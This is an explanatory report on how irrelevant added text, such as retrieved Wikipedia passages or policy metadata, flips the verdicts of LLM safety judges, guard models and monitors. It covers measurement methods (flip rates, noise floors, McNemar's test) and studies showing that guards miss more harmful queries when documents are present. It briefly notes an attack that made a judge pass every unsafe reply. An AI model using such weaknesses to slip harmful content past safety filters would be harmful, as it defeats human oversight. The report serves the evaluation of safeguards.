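# How harmless, irrelevant context changes the verdicts of LLM safety judges

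## What is a safety judge, and what counts as harmless context?

A safety judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that labels text or the behaviour of an AI agent as safe or unsafe. People who deploy LLMs need to know when a user asks for something dangerous and when a model supplies it. There is too much material for human reviewers to check, so a second model does most of the labelling. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) lists the main uses: benchmarks that score a model offline, automated red-teaming (systematic attempts to provoke harmful output), and live filters around a deployed chatbot.

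A safety judge's verdict should depend on the request or reply it is judging. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some judges changed their verdicts when experimenters placed harmless text next to the request or reply, even though the text had no bearing on whether it was safe.

### Guard models, graders and monitors

LLMs process text as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a window of 128,000 tokens was a novelty in November 2023. Leading models now accept a million, but safety judges often have much smaller windows.

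A guard model screens single requests or replies, and is usually a small model trained for the purpose. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one from Meta, with seven billion parameters and training inputs of up to 4,096 tokens. Its input has four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to classify either the user's messages or the chatbot's, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and follows "unsafe" with a list of the categories violated. In the paper's worked example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests going to the zoo and stealing one. The request counts as safe, but the reply is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning.

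The words "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens for Llama Guard, so the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as its first token can serve as a score. An operator turns the score into a label by choosing a threshold, such as 0.5. A lower threshold catches more unsafe text but also blocks more safe text. At a threshold of 0.5, a large drop in the score from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't change the label, while a small drop from 0.52 to 0.48 changes it from "unsafe" to "safe".

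A grader is a general-purpose model that researchers prompt to score outputs or transcripts in a safety benchmark. A transcript records an AI agent's messages, its calls to tools such as a web browser or a payment system, and the results of those calls. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) examines graders that read a transcript together with a written safety policy and return SAFE or UNSAFE. Benchmarks use that verdict as a proxy for the truth, and model rankings and deployment decisions depend on it.

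The policy can require a judge to do more than spot a forbidden subject. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that has the judge first assign a text to a category and then rate its severity. The judge can make a mistake at either step. The sentence "women have historically been discriminated against" falls under violence and hate, but it counts as safe because it is neutral information and so has low severity.

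A monitor reads an agent's transcript and reports suspicious behaviour. Many monitors return a number. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that give each transcript a suspicion score, which an operator can use to decide which transcripts a person should look at. The transcripts came from an agent handling bank transfers, and some ran past 30,000 tokens.

These names describe jobs more than models. For example, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, used OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-oss models as guard models simply by giving them Llama Guard's prompt. A judge's job determines how much harmless text it normally receives. A guard model may receive a single question with no other context, while a monitor's input is mostly routine, harmless work even when the agent has done something wrong.

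### One request, judged twice

Suppose a user types "How do I steal a tiger from a zoo?" Given only this question, a guard model with a policy against criminal planning correctly returns "unsafe". Now suppose the same message begins with an encyclopedia paragraph about the history of lighthouses. The paragraph is harmless and irrelevant to the request, so the correct label is still "unsafe". If the guard model now returns "safe", the filter lets the request through.

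Such a change is possible because the model computes its answer from the whole input, so the policy, the lighthouse paragraph and the tiger text all affect the probability of the first output token. The model's instruction is to classify the user's message, which now includes the lighthouse paragraph. Chat products routinely create similar inputs when they fetch documents to go with a user's question.

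The requirement that the guard model has just broken is called invariance: adding harmless context to an item should leave the verdict on the item as it was. With g for the judge, x for the item and c for the harmless context, it reads

g(x) = g(x + c), for every c that does not change the correct label of x.

She and her colleagues state it in this form for requests, with retrieved documents as the added text. For replies they write a matching condition, g(x, y) = g(x + c, y), in which c is added to the request x and the reply y stays fixed. They reason that a general-purpose guard model should respond to the harmfulness of the request or the reply, regardless of any benign documents around it. The equation assumes that a judge always gives the same answer to the same input. Real judges are slightly inconsistent, so a raw count of changed verdicts (the flip rate) includes some noise.

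Invariance is necessary but not sufficient for a good judge. A program that prints "unsafe" for every input satisfies the equation but is worthless. Similarly, Weng and colleagues point out that a judge that ignored the written policy would pass any test of stability under rewording but fail as soon as the policy's meaning changed.

### Misses and false alarms

A judge can be wrong in two directions. The miss rate is the share of unsafe items that it calls safe, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe items that it calls unsafe. Many papers call these the false negative rate and the false positive rate. Eiras and colleagues measured both for four openly available judges on 100 chatbot replies, 50 of them unsafe and 50 safe by the majority vote of three human annotators. Their rates correspond to these counts:

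| Judge | Unsafe replies called safe (of 50) | Safe replies called unsafe (of 50) | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 11 | 12% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 5 | 50% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 6 | 4% | 12% |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 2% | 12% |

ShieldGemma has the fewest false alarms of the four but misses half of the unsafe replies, an imbalance that its 70% accuracy doesn't show. With only 50 safe and 50 unsafe replies, one reply changes a rate by two percentage points, so the gap between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard means very little.

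The distinction between misses and false alarms matters for harmless context because added text may push a judge's verdicts in one direction. If it pushes them towards "safe", misses rise and false alarms fall, and overall accuracy on a balanced test can barely change. In a live filter, a miss lets a dangerous request through, while a false alarm turns away an innocent user. In a benchmark, misses make the tested model look safer than it is. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), by Shu Yang and five co-authors, applies the same two measures to monitors.

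### Where the boundary runs

The lighthouse paragraph is off-topic text, the clearest case of harmless context. To produce such text, She and colleagues drew random passages from Wikipedia. Alloula and colleagues took prompts with explanatory notes attached and shuffled the notes so that each prompt came with a different prompt's note. Weng and colleagues added version tags, audit timestamps and evaluator IDs to the safety policy, none of which change what the policy forbids.

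On-topic text can be equally harmless. An encyclopedia entry on how zoos house tigers uses many of the same words as the question about stealing one, but it doesn't help the thief or excuse the request. She et al. obtained such text by searching Wikipedia for each request and taking the top five passages.

A change of style, by contrast, rewrites the item without adding anything to it. Eiras and colleagues had another model retell their 100 replies as stories, and new human annotations of the stories matched all the original labels. Even so, the HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 unsafe replies after the retelling, up from 6, and WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6. Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer unsafe reply but flagged three more safe replies as unsafe.

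Some added text ought to change the verdict. Alloula and colleagues imagine a policy that forbids talk of alcohol and a prompt that uses an invented slang word, "alky". A judge whose training data didn't include the word may well label the prompt safe. If the input also explains that "alky" means alcohol and is spelled that way to evade keyword filters, the judge should label it unsafe. The researchers tested this with 194 English prompts built around words and events from after July 2024. Adding correct explanations raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1 where both misses and false alarms lower the score.

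This case shows that the equation is incomplete. The definition of "alky" did not change the correct label, because the prompt was already about alcohol, but it gave the judge evidence about what that label was. Harmless context must therefore leave the correct label unchanged and also carry no evidence about it. Text about lighthouses easily meets both conditions. On-topic text is less certain to meet them, because a search engine selects passages that overlap with the request, and a passage may occasionally explain a term the judge did not know. Some of the verdict changes that on-topic passages cause could be legitimate corrections.

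Finally, an attacker may write text to deceive the judge. Eiras and colleagues tried several such attacks, and under the worst one, a judge classified every unsafe reply as safe. This text differs from the other kinds because the attacker chooses it for its effect on the verdict. Results under attack therefore show how badly a judge can fail when someone is looking for its weak point, but they are a poor guide to how often it fails otherwise.

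In this report, "harmless context" means off-topic text or harmless on-topic text. The report discusses changes of style, informative additions and deceptive text only for comparison.

### History: distraction before safety judges

Research on harmless distraction began with school arithmetic. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 word problems that models at the time could mostly solve and added one irrelevant sentence to each. For example, they added a sentence about the age of Claire's father to a problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire. The accuracy of one OpenAI model, prompted to reason step by step, fell from 95% on the original problems to 72% with an added sentence, and it solved only 6 of the 100 problems regardless of which sentence was added. Accuracy was lower with on-topic sentences (63%) than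 with off-topic ones (81%). Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that models were still significantly sensitive to irrelevant context, using artificial problems that let them control the amount of distraction.

Researchers soon applied the idea to LLMs that judge the quality of answers. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, asked 16 models to choose between two answers, labelled System Star and System Square, after inserting a remark such as "System Star likes to eat oranges and apples." The remark influenced about half of the models. Vicuna, a small open model, was counted as distracted in 78% of comparisons, GPT-4 in none, and human annotators in 35%. Random choice would give about 25%. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, then listed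 "distraction" among twelve biases of LLM judges and added a control, a second run on the unchanged input. ChatGPT kept its preference in 71% of cases after an irrelevant remark and in 91% on a plain repeat. For Claude 3.5 the figures were 88% and 92%, so most of its changes would have happened without the remark. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) applies the test to models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token, and finds them 3.5 percentage points steadier under distraction than conventional ones.

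These findings may not apply to safety judges. A choice between two decent answers is easily changed, and Ye et al. suspect that small differences in quality explain why their judges were less consistent on some datasets than on others. There is less room for doubt when a judge decides whether a plan to steal a tiger is harmful. Later studies therefore tested safety verdicts directly, with mixed results. She et al. found that harmless Wikipedia passages changed verdicts from every guard model they tried, while Alloula et al. found that irrelevant notes caused no notable drop in their judges' F1 scores. Both results can be true because an overall score can stay about the same while individual verdicts change in both directions.

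## How can a real change of verdict be told from noise?

To test whether harmless context affects a judge, experimenters have it judge the same item twice, once alone and once with the added text. This is called a paired design, and it matters because safety items vary so much. If experimenters instead added a paragraph about lighthouses to one set of requests and left a different set unchanged, a gap in the verdicts might only mean that one set contained harder requests.

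Comparing verdicts with and without the added text is fair only if nothing else changes. A chatbot given documents along with a question will write a different reply, so She and colleagues keep the reply fixed when they test verdicts on replies.

### Counting flips

A flip is a pair whose two verdicts differ. The simplest measure is

flip rate = (number of items whose verdict flips) / (number of items)

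Calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct verdicts, so She and colleagues could use it on 54,179 chatbot replies that had no safety labels. Weng and colleagues prefer it to a difference in accuracy because the labels used to measure accuracy can be wrong on ambiguous items.

The drawback is that the flip rate counts a corrected mistake the same as a new one. Where labels exist, She and colleagues separate negative flips (from right to wrong) from positive flips (from wrong to right) and report

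negative flip ratio = (number of negative flips) / (number of all flips)

A hypothetical example shows how these measures relate to accuracy. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 items and gets 925 right. With harmless text added, 40 verdicts go from right to wrong and 35 go from wrong to right.

| | Right with added text | Wrong with added text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 885 | 40 | 925 |
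| Wrong without it | 35 | 40 | 75 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls only from 92.5% to 92.0%, but 75 of the 1,000 verdicts flip, a flip rate of 7.5%. Of these, 40 change from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right. The judge can look stable if we measure only accuracy, because most of these changes cancel out, so we also need the flip rate, which counts all 75.

The negative flip ratio here is 40/75, or 53%. A ratio above one half doesn't show that the added text does more harm than chance would, because this judge started with 925 correct verdicts and only 75 wrong ones. If every verdict were equally likely to flip, 92.5% of flips would be negative, meaning from correct to wrong.

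Studies also use different denominators. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counts only the items the judge got right at first and reports the share it later gets wrong. In the example, that share is 40/925, or 4.3%. The same verdicts can thus yield a "flip rate" of 7.5% or 4.3%, depending on the definition.

### Why a judge disagrees with itself

Some of the 75 flips might have happened without the added text. To find out how many, Weng and colleagues gave each judge identical input three times and counted how often two of its verdicts disagreed. This rate, called the noise floor, ranged from 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. It was almost as high, at 6.3%, for GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model.

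These judges ran at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero it always picks the token with the highest score. The same input should then always produce the same output, but in practice it often doesn't.

The reason is that computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add the numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch and still give different results when the request lands in another one. Users can't control which batch their request lands in. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025),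 varying batch sizes are the largest source of this noise. *DiFR* (2025) describes another source in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. Other users' tokens can affect which sub-networks are used.

Differences in the last digits matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small open model on 32,640 token choices, first one input at a time and then in batches of 32. The winning token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of choices where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, which corresponds to odds of about 51 to 49. Repeating the unbatched run changed nothing, so batching was the cause.

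When a guard model gives its verdict in the first token, rounding won't change the verdict on an item with a 0.95 probability of "unsafe", but it may change the verdict on an item near the threshold. Judges that write a rationale before the verdict have more chances to diverge, since one changed token alters the input for every token after it. In a separate test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty on school mathematics, 53.8% of the generated answers differed in at least one token between two batch sizes.

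They also found that noise can depend on the length of the input. With batches of 32, more than half of the token choices had slightly different scores at lengths of 256 and 288 tokens, but none did at 320, 384 or 512. This pattern comes from one model on one type of chip and may not hold elsewhere. It still complicates research on harmless context, because adding text makes the input longer and may therefore change the noise. The safe procedure is to rerun each item both with and without the added text.

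Operators who run their own judge can remove much of this noise. SGLang, the serving software that LMSYS describes, has a deterministic mode that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. *DiFR* points out that such methods give identical results only while the hardware and software stay the same. People who rent a judge from a commercial provider usually can't choose the hardware or software, so they have to measure the noise instead.

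Measuring it once is not enough. Weng and colleagues ran their four main judges again at a later date, on transcripts from another benchmark, and with a second safety policy. The noise floors moved a good deal:

| Judge | Main experiment | Later date | Other benchmark | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 6.5% | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 7.6% |
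| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 4.8% | 1.4% | 3.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 looks almost noiseless in the main experiment, but with the second policy it is nearly as noisy as GPT-5.4-mini. The samples are small, 150 to 500 items, so differences of about one percentage point mean little, but a rise from 0.7% to 7.6% is too large to dismiss for that reason. Going from three reruns to six changed the estimates by at most 0.4 percentage points. A noise floor is specific to a judge, a policy, a set of items and a date, so one borrowed from another study may be several times too high or too low.

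### Two definitions of the noise floor

Researchers calculate the noise floor in two ways that give different numbers. Suppose a judge gives its less common verdict on an item with probability p. Two runs disagree when one gives the less common verdict and the other doesn't, which can happen in two orders:

probability that two runs disagree = 2p(1 − p)

Weng and colleagues estimate this by comparing each pair of their three runs and reporting the share of pairs that disagree.

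Zhou and colleagues also run the judge three times, but they report the share of items whose three verdicts are not all the same. All three agree with probability p³ + (1 − p)³, so

probability that three runs are not all alike = 1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

which is half as much again. For p = 0.1 the two figures are 18% and 27%.

The ratio doesn't depend on p, because three yes-or-no verdicts that are not all alike must split two to one, and then two of the three pairs disagree. Readers can therefore convert one measure into the other. The 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini would be 10.2% by Zhou and colleagues' definition. The highest noise floor Zhou and colleagues report, 4.8% for DeepSeek-Chat, would be 3.2% by Weng and colleagues' definition.

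A flip compares one run with one other run, so the right figure to subtract from a flip rate is the share of pairs that disagree. The stricter definition sets a threshold 1.5 times as high, which makes it more likely to miss a real effect but less likely to mistake noise for one.

When the reference verdict is the majority of several runs, a new run disagrees with it less often than with a single run, because the majority is more stable. If each run has a 10% chance of giving the less common verdict, a new run disagrees with the majority of three earlier runs 12% of the time, while two single runs disagree 18% of the time. Weng and colleagues use a majority of three as each item's reference verdict but subtract the noise floor for pairs of single runs, so their corrected figures are probably too low.

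### The excess flip rate

The corrected figure is

excess flip rate = flip rate − noise floor

Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts, depending on the kind of rewording, and Gemini 3 Flash changed roughly 9%. Subtracting the rate at which each judge changes its verdicts when the policy wording stays the same leaves an excess of 1.1% for GPT-5.4-mini, too little to distinguish from zero, and 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. So most of GPT-5.4-mini's changes were noise, while most of Gemini 3 Flash's were caused by the rewording. Some of the changes seen after adding policy metadata may also be noise.

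Subtraction removes noise on average, but it doesn't reveal every effect. Let p be the probability that a judge returns "unsafe" for an item on its own, and q the probability once the context is there. A run without context and a run with it disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the noise floor 2p(1 − p) leaves

excess flip rate for the item = (q − p)(1 − 2p)

If the context has no effect, q equals p and the excess is zero. If the context turns a firm "safe" (p = 0.02) into a firm "unsafe" (q = 0.98), the excess is 0.92, close to the value of 1 for a certain flip. But if the judge was equally likely to give either verdict (p = 0.5), the excess is zero whatever the context does. And if the context makes an uncertain judge more consistent, say by moving it from p = 0.2 to q = 0, the excess is −0.12. Such items offset real flips on other items when the excess is averaged.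 The average can therefore be negative, like the −0.8% that Weng and colleagues report for GPT-5.6-sol, and an average near zero does not prove that the judge ignores the context.

Detecting a small excess over the noise floor also requires many items. Weng and colleagues calculate that a researcher whose judge has a noise floor of 5% needs about 185 items for an 80% chance of detecting an excess of five percentage points, and about 477 items for an excess of three points.

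### Testing for direction

McNemar's test, the standard tool for paired yes-or-no data, tests whether the added text pushes verdicts one way. Zhou and colleagues use its exact form. The test considers only the items whose verdicts flipped. If the flips were equally likely to go either way, each would be like a fair coin toss, so the test calculates how often fair coins would produce a split at least as lopsided as the one observed.

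In the constructed example there are 75 flips, 40 one way and 35 the other. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 64% of the time, so the test does not detect a shift in either direction. The split would need to be at least as uneven as 47 to 28 to pass the usual 5% threshold.

The test needs no noise floor, because random disagreement between runs produces flips in both directions equally often on average and so rarely creates a lopsided split. But it ignores the total number of flips. A judge that changes 7.5% of its verdicts, about equally in both directions, passes just like a judge that changes none.

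A nearly even split between new errors and corrections can also hide a strong shift towards "safe". Suppose that all 40 new errors in the example are unsafe items that the judge now calls safe, and all 35 corrections are safe items that it no longer flags. Then all 75 flips go from "unsafe" to "safe". A McNemar test on right against wrong would still compare 40 with 35, but the same test on safe against unsafe would compare 75 with 0, a split that is very unlikely to arise by chance. Researchers with a mixed set of items should run the second version, or test safe and unsafe items separately.

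To check whether the total number of flips is more than noise, Zhou and colleagues use a second paired test, which compares whether each item's verdict changed with the added text and whether it changed on a plain rerun. If a plain rerun of the 1,000 items changed 10 verdicts, the excess flip rate would be 6.5%, and most of the 75 flips would need an explanation other than noise. If it changed 70, noise could account for almost all of the flips.

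### Balanced flips in language models generally

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found the pattern in the constructed example in eight language models. They tested question answering rather than safety verdicts, but theirs is the most thorough measurement of how irrelevant text changes individual answers.

The researchers added meaningless text, with no facts, arguments or instructions that could bear on the answer. They made up a vocabulary of 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", and removed any that were real English words. They then strung these pseudo-words together into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each and placed them in a separate message before the question.

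The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). There were 500 questions from each, except GPQA-Diamond, which had 190. Each model answered every question 20 times without context and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten contexts. Reasoning, which reduces the effect, was off or at its lowest setting.

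Repeated answers let the researchers work with probabilities in place of single flips. For question i, the change is

Δᵢ = (share of correct answers with context) − (share of correct answers without context)

If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time without context and 40% of the time with it, Δᵢ is −0.5. Averaging Δᵢ over all questions gives the ordinary change in accuracy, where gains and losses cancel. Zhang and colleagues add two measures that avoid this. Instability is the average size of the change, whatever its direction:

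Instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

where N is the number of questions. Worst-tail Degradation is the average loss on the tenth of the questions that suffered most:

Worst-tail Degradation = −(average of Δᵢ over the 10% of questions with the lowest Δᵢ)

If accuracy on one question falls from 90% to 40% and accuracy on another rises from 40% to 90%, average accuracy doesn't change, but Instability is 50%. However, each Δᵢ is an average over ten contexts, so a question can still count as unchanged if one context lowers its accuracy and another raises it.

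Instability and Worst-tail Degradation would both be above zero even for a model that ignored the context. The models ran at temperature 1, where answers vary by design. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of 20 answers will often differ by two or three correct ones. Instability adds up such differences without regard to sign, and Worst-tail Degradation selects the questions where chance lowered the score most. To correct for this, the researchers simulated experiments in which the context had no effect. They drew both the "with context" and the "without context" answers at random from the same 20 context-free answers, calculated the two measures, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average of each measure is its noise floor, which they subtracted from the observed value.

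The results for MMLU-Pro, in per cent, show how much this matters:

| Model | Accuracy without context | Change in accuracy | Instability before correction | Noise floor | Instability after correction | Worst-tail Degradation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
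| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 67.9 | +0.1 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

In the clearest case, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy stayed at 78.0%, but on the tenth of the questions that the pseudo-words hurt most, it lost about 20 percentage points more than noise would explain. Gains on other questions made up for the loss. Across all eight models, the most improved and most damaged tenths of the questions accounted for 88.3% of all the change.

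The other benchmarks repeat the pattern, with some exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA-Diamond from the meaningless text and had the highest Instability, 13.6%. Mistral Large 3 had the highest Worst-tail Degradation, 53.2%, on the same benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, which an accuracy score alone would have revealed. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest model without reasoning, with Instability of at most 4.9% on any benchmark. Low values on Humanity's Last Exam are not very informative, because a model that gets 4% of the questions right has few correct answers to lose.

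Some of the answers that changed were to very easy questions. Without context, GPT-5.4 correctly named Liverpool as second in its 2018–19 Champions League group, but with pseudo-words in front of the question it named Napoli. When asked which vowel lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, it chose Z, which is not a vowel, without context, and correctly chose E with the pseudo-words.

Two checks make noise an unlikely explanation. First, the researchers used half of the answers to pick out the worst tenth of the questions and measured the loss on the other half, so that bad luck in the selection could not inflate the result. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, this gave a loss of 29.0 points, close to the corrected figure of 26.2. Second, they ran smaller open models themselves and read off the probability of the correct option without random sampling. With 1,000 tokens of context, Qwen3.5-9B still had Instability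 of 6.3% and Worst-tail Degradation of 21.3% on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro. More accurate models were not always steadier. The version of Gemma 4 12B trained to follow instructions was 20 points more accurate than the base version, but its Worst-tail Degradation was 40.7% against 24.5%.

#### Length and kind of context

Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to cause measurable Instability, and longer text generally caused more, up to a point. Worst-tail Degradation for GPT-5.4 kept rising as the text grew from 10 tokens to 100, 1,000 and 10,000, while for GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100.

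The length of the added text also changed which questions it affected. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens and by 100 tokens had a correlation of 0.59, so largely the same questions were affected. Between 10 and 10,000 tokens, the correlation was only 0.08. For GPT-5.5, the two correlations were 0.54 and 0.24. Tests with short additions therefore do little to predict which questions will go wrong with long ones.

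Pseudo-words are an artificial kind of context, so Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with random tokens, random web pages, and earlier questions with their answers. All three caused instability, and the earlier questions caused the most, perhaps because they look most like the task. The different kinds of context affected some of the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

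#### Different models, different questions

Different questions were fragile for different models. The average correlation between two models' changes on MMLU-Pro was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.02. The most damaged tenths of the questions for any two models also overlapped little. Questions in both tenths made up 9% of the questions in either, against 5% expected by chance.

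Noisy measurements can hide a real correlation between models, so the researchers checked how reliable their measurements were. They split the answers for each model in half and correlated the changes in the two halves. The correlation averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. With measurements that reliable, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have shown up as at least 0.22. Each model's changes are therefore stable, but other models don't share them.

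Ambiguous wording didn't explain the changes either. In an analysis of GPT-5.4, answers to questions that other models had marked as ambiguous changed no more than answers to the rest. The model's own uncertainty predicted the changes better. Its answers tended to change more on questions it got right only some of the time without context, with a modest correlation of 0.21, but nothing indicated whether they would get better or worse.

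#### What carries over to safety judges

These percentages can't serve as estimates for safety verdicts. The models ran at temperature 1 and answered hard questions, such as graduate-level chemistry, that were often open-ended or had ten options. Safety judges usually choose between two labels at temperature zero, and many of their items are clear-cut. If uncertain items change most, judges should change their verdicts on clear-cut items less often than these models changed their answers to hard questions.

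Safety judges also tend to fail on different items from one another. When Weng and colleagues reworded their policy, the transcripts whose verdicts flipped overlapped by less than 20% for every pair of judges. Testing one judge is therefore a poor guide to which items another will get wrong.

The two measures also apply here, and for some guard models they would take fewer runs to calculate. Zhang and colleagues needed 40 answers per question because they could see only the models' answers. Anyone who runs Llama Guard can read the probability of "unsafe" directly, so one run with the added text and one without are enough to calculate Δᵢ. This would also detect changes in probability that don't change the label, which a flip rate misses.

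## Does one harmless document change a guard model's verdict?

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. A guard model that runs before the search receives only the question, while one that runs afterward also receives several paragraphs of reference material.

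An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) had already shown in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* that such passages affect the models that write the answers. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Most gave many more unsafe replies with the passages. Llama 3 8B's rate, for instance, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Guard models are supposed to catch these replies, so in October 2025 She and colleagues tested whether such passages affect the guards too.

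### The experiment

The experiment tested five guards: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, both set to low reasoning effort. All five received the same instructions and list of 16 forbidden categories, and ran at temperature zero.

The 6,795 harmful queries came from seven public benchmarks. Nearly half came from one of them, AART, so the averages are weighted towards its style of question.

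The researchers took the documents from English Wikipedia, which they cut into about 28 million passages of at least 1,000 characters each. For each query, they picked five passages with BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. The message template started with an instruction to answer from the documents and the model's own knowledge, followed by the five passages and then the question. For the question about stealing a tiger, a guard model would receive five long paragraphs, probably about tigers or zoos, and then one line about the theft.

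In the first of two tasks, each guard judged the user's query, once on its own and once inside the full message. Every query was harmful, so the correct verdict was always "unsafe".

In the second job, the guard judged a chatbot's reply. Eight chat models answered the full messages, producing 54,179 replies after the researchers dropped 181 cases that were too long for a model. The guard judged each reply twice, once with the query alone and once with the full message, including its documents. The replies had no safety labels, so the researchers could count how often the verdict changed but not how often it was wrong.

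### Verdicts on queries

With five documents added, the guards changed their verdicts on an average of 10.9% of the harmful queries, and their miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. GPT-oss-120B changed 3% of its verdicts, while Llama Guard 4, the newest Llama Guard, changed 24%. Llama Guard 3 changed the fewest verdicts of the Llama Guards.

Most of these flips were new errors. The researchers put the share of negative flips at 72%, but this is an average of the five guards' separate shares, so a guard with few flips counts as much as a guard with many. Counting all flips together gives a worse figure. Because every query is harmful, each flip is either a new miss or a corrected one, and the two averages above determine both (in percentage points):

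new misses + corrected misses = 10.9

new misses − corrected misses = 7.3

The average guard newly missed 9.1 of every 100 harmful queries and newly caught 1.8. About 83% of all verdict changes were for the worse.

She and colleagues treated the guards' verdicts as repeatable and reported no second run on identical input, so the share of flips caused by noise is unknown. This does little to weaken the average result, because random flips largely cancel out and can't explain a net rise of 7.3 points in the miss rate. At most, noise could account for the 1.8 points of corrections and a similar number of new misses, which together make up about a third of all the flips.

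The gap can matter more for a single guard. GPT-oss-120B's 3% flip rate is within the range of noise floors that Weng and colleagues found for other judges, so it could be mostly noise, but Llama Guard 4's 24% rate is too high for that.

### Verdicts on replies

When the guards judged replies, the documents changed 8.4% of verdicts on average, ranging from 5% to 15%. The ranking of the guards also changed. GPT-oss-20B was the second steadiest on queries but the least steady on replies. Llama Guard 4 was the worst on queries but the steadiest Llama Guard on replies. A guard's results on one task are therefore a poor guide to how it will do on the other.

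The researchers labelled 30 flipped replies to harmful queries by hand for each guard, 150 in all, to find out whether the flips were errors or corrections. They also labelled 10 flipped replies per guard from a separate set of safe queries. The table shows how many flips changed a correct verdict to a wrong one.

| Guard model | Replies to harmful queries (of 30 flips) | Replies to safe queries (of 10 flips) |
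|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 17 | 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 24 | 7 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 22 | 4 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 23 | 3 |
| All five | 96 of 150 (64%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |

These samples are small. An average guard flipped on more than 4,500 of the 54,179 replies, and the researchers labelled 30 of those. Still, the total for harmful queries was 96 to 54, and noise alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in a thousand tries. So the documents did make the guards' verdicts on replies worse. If the 64% held for all the flipped replies, accuracy would fall by a little over two percentage points.

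The figures for individual guards are much less certain. Llama Guard 3 seems to have made fewer errors with the documents, with 20 corrections and 10 new errors, but chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in ten. The columns for safe queries are based on only ten flips each, too few to support a ranking.

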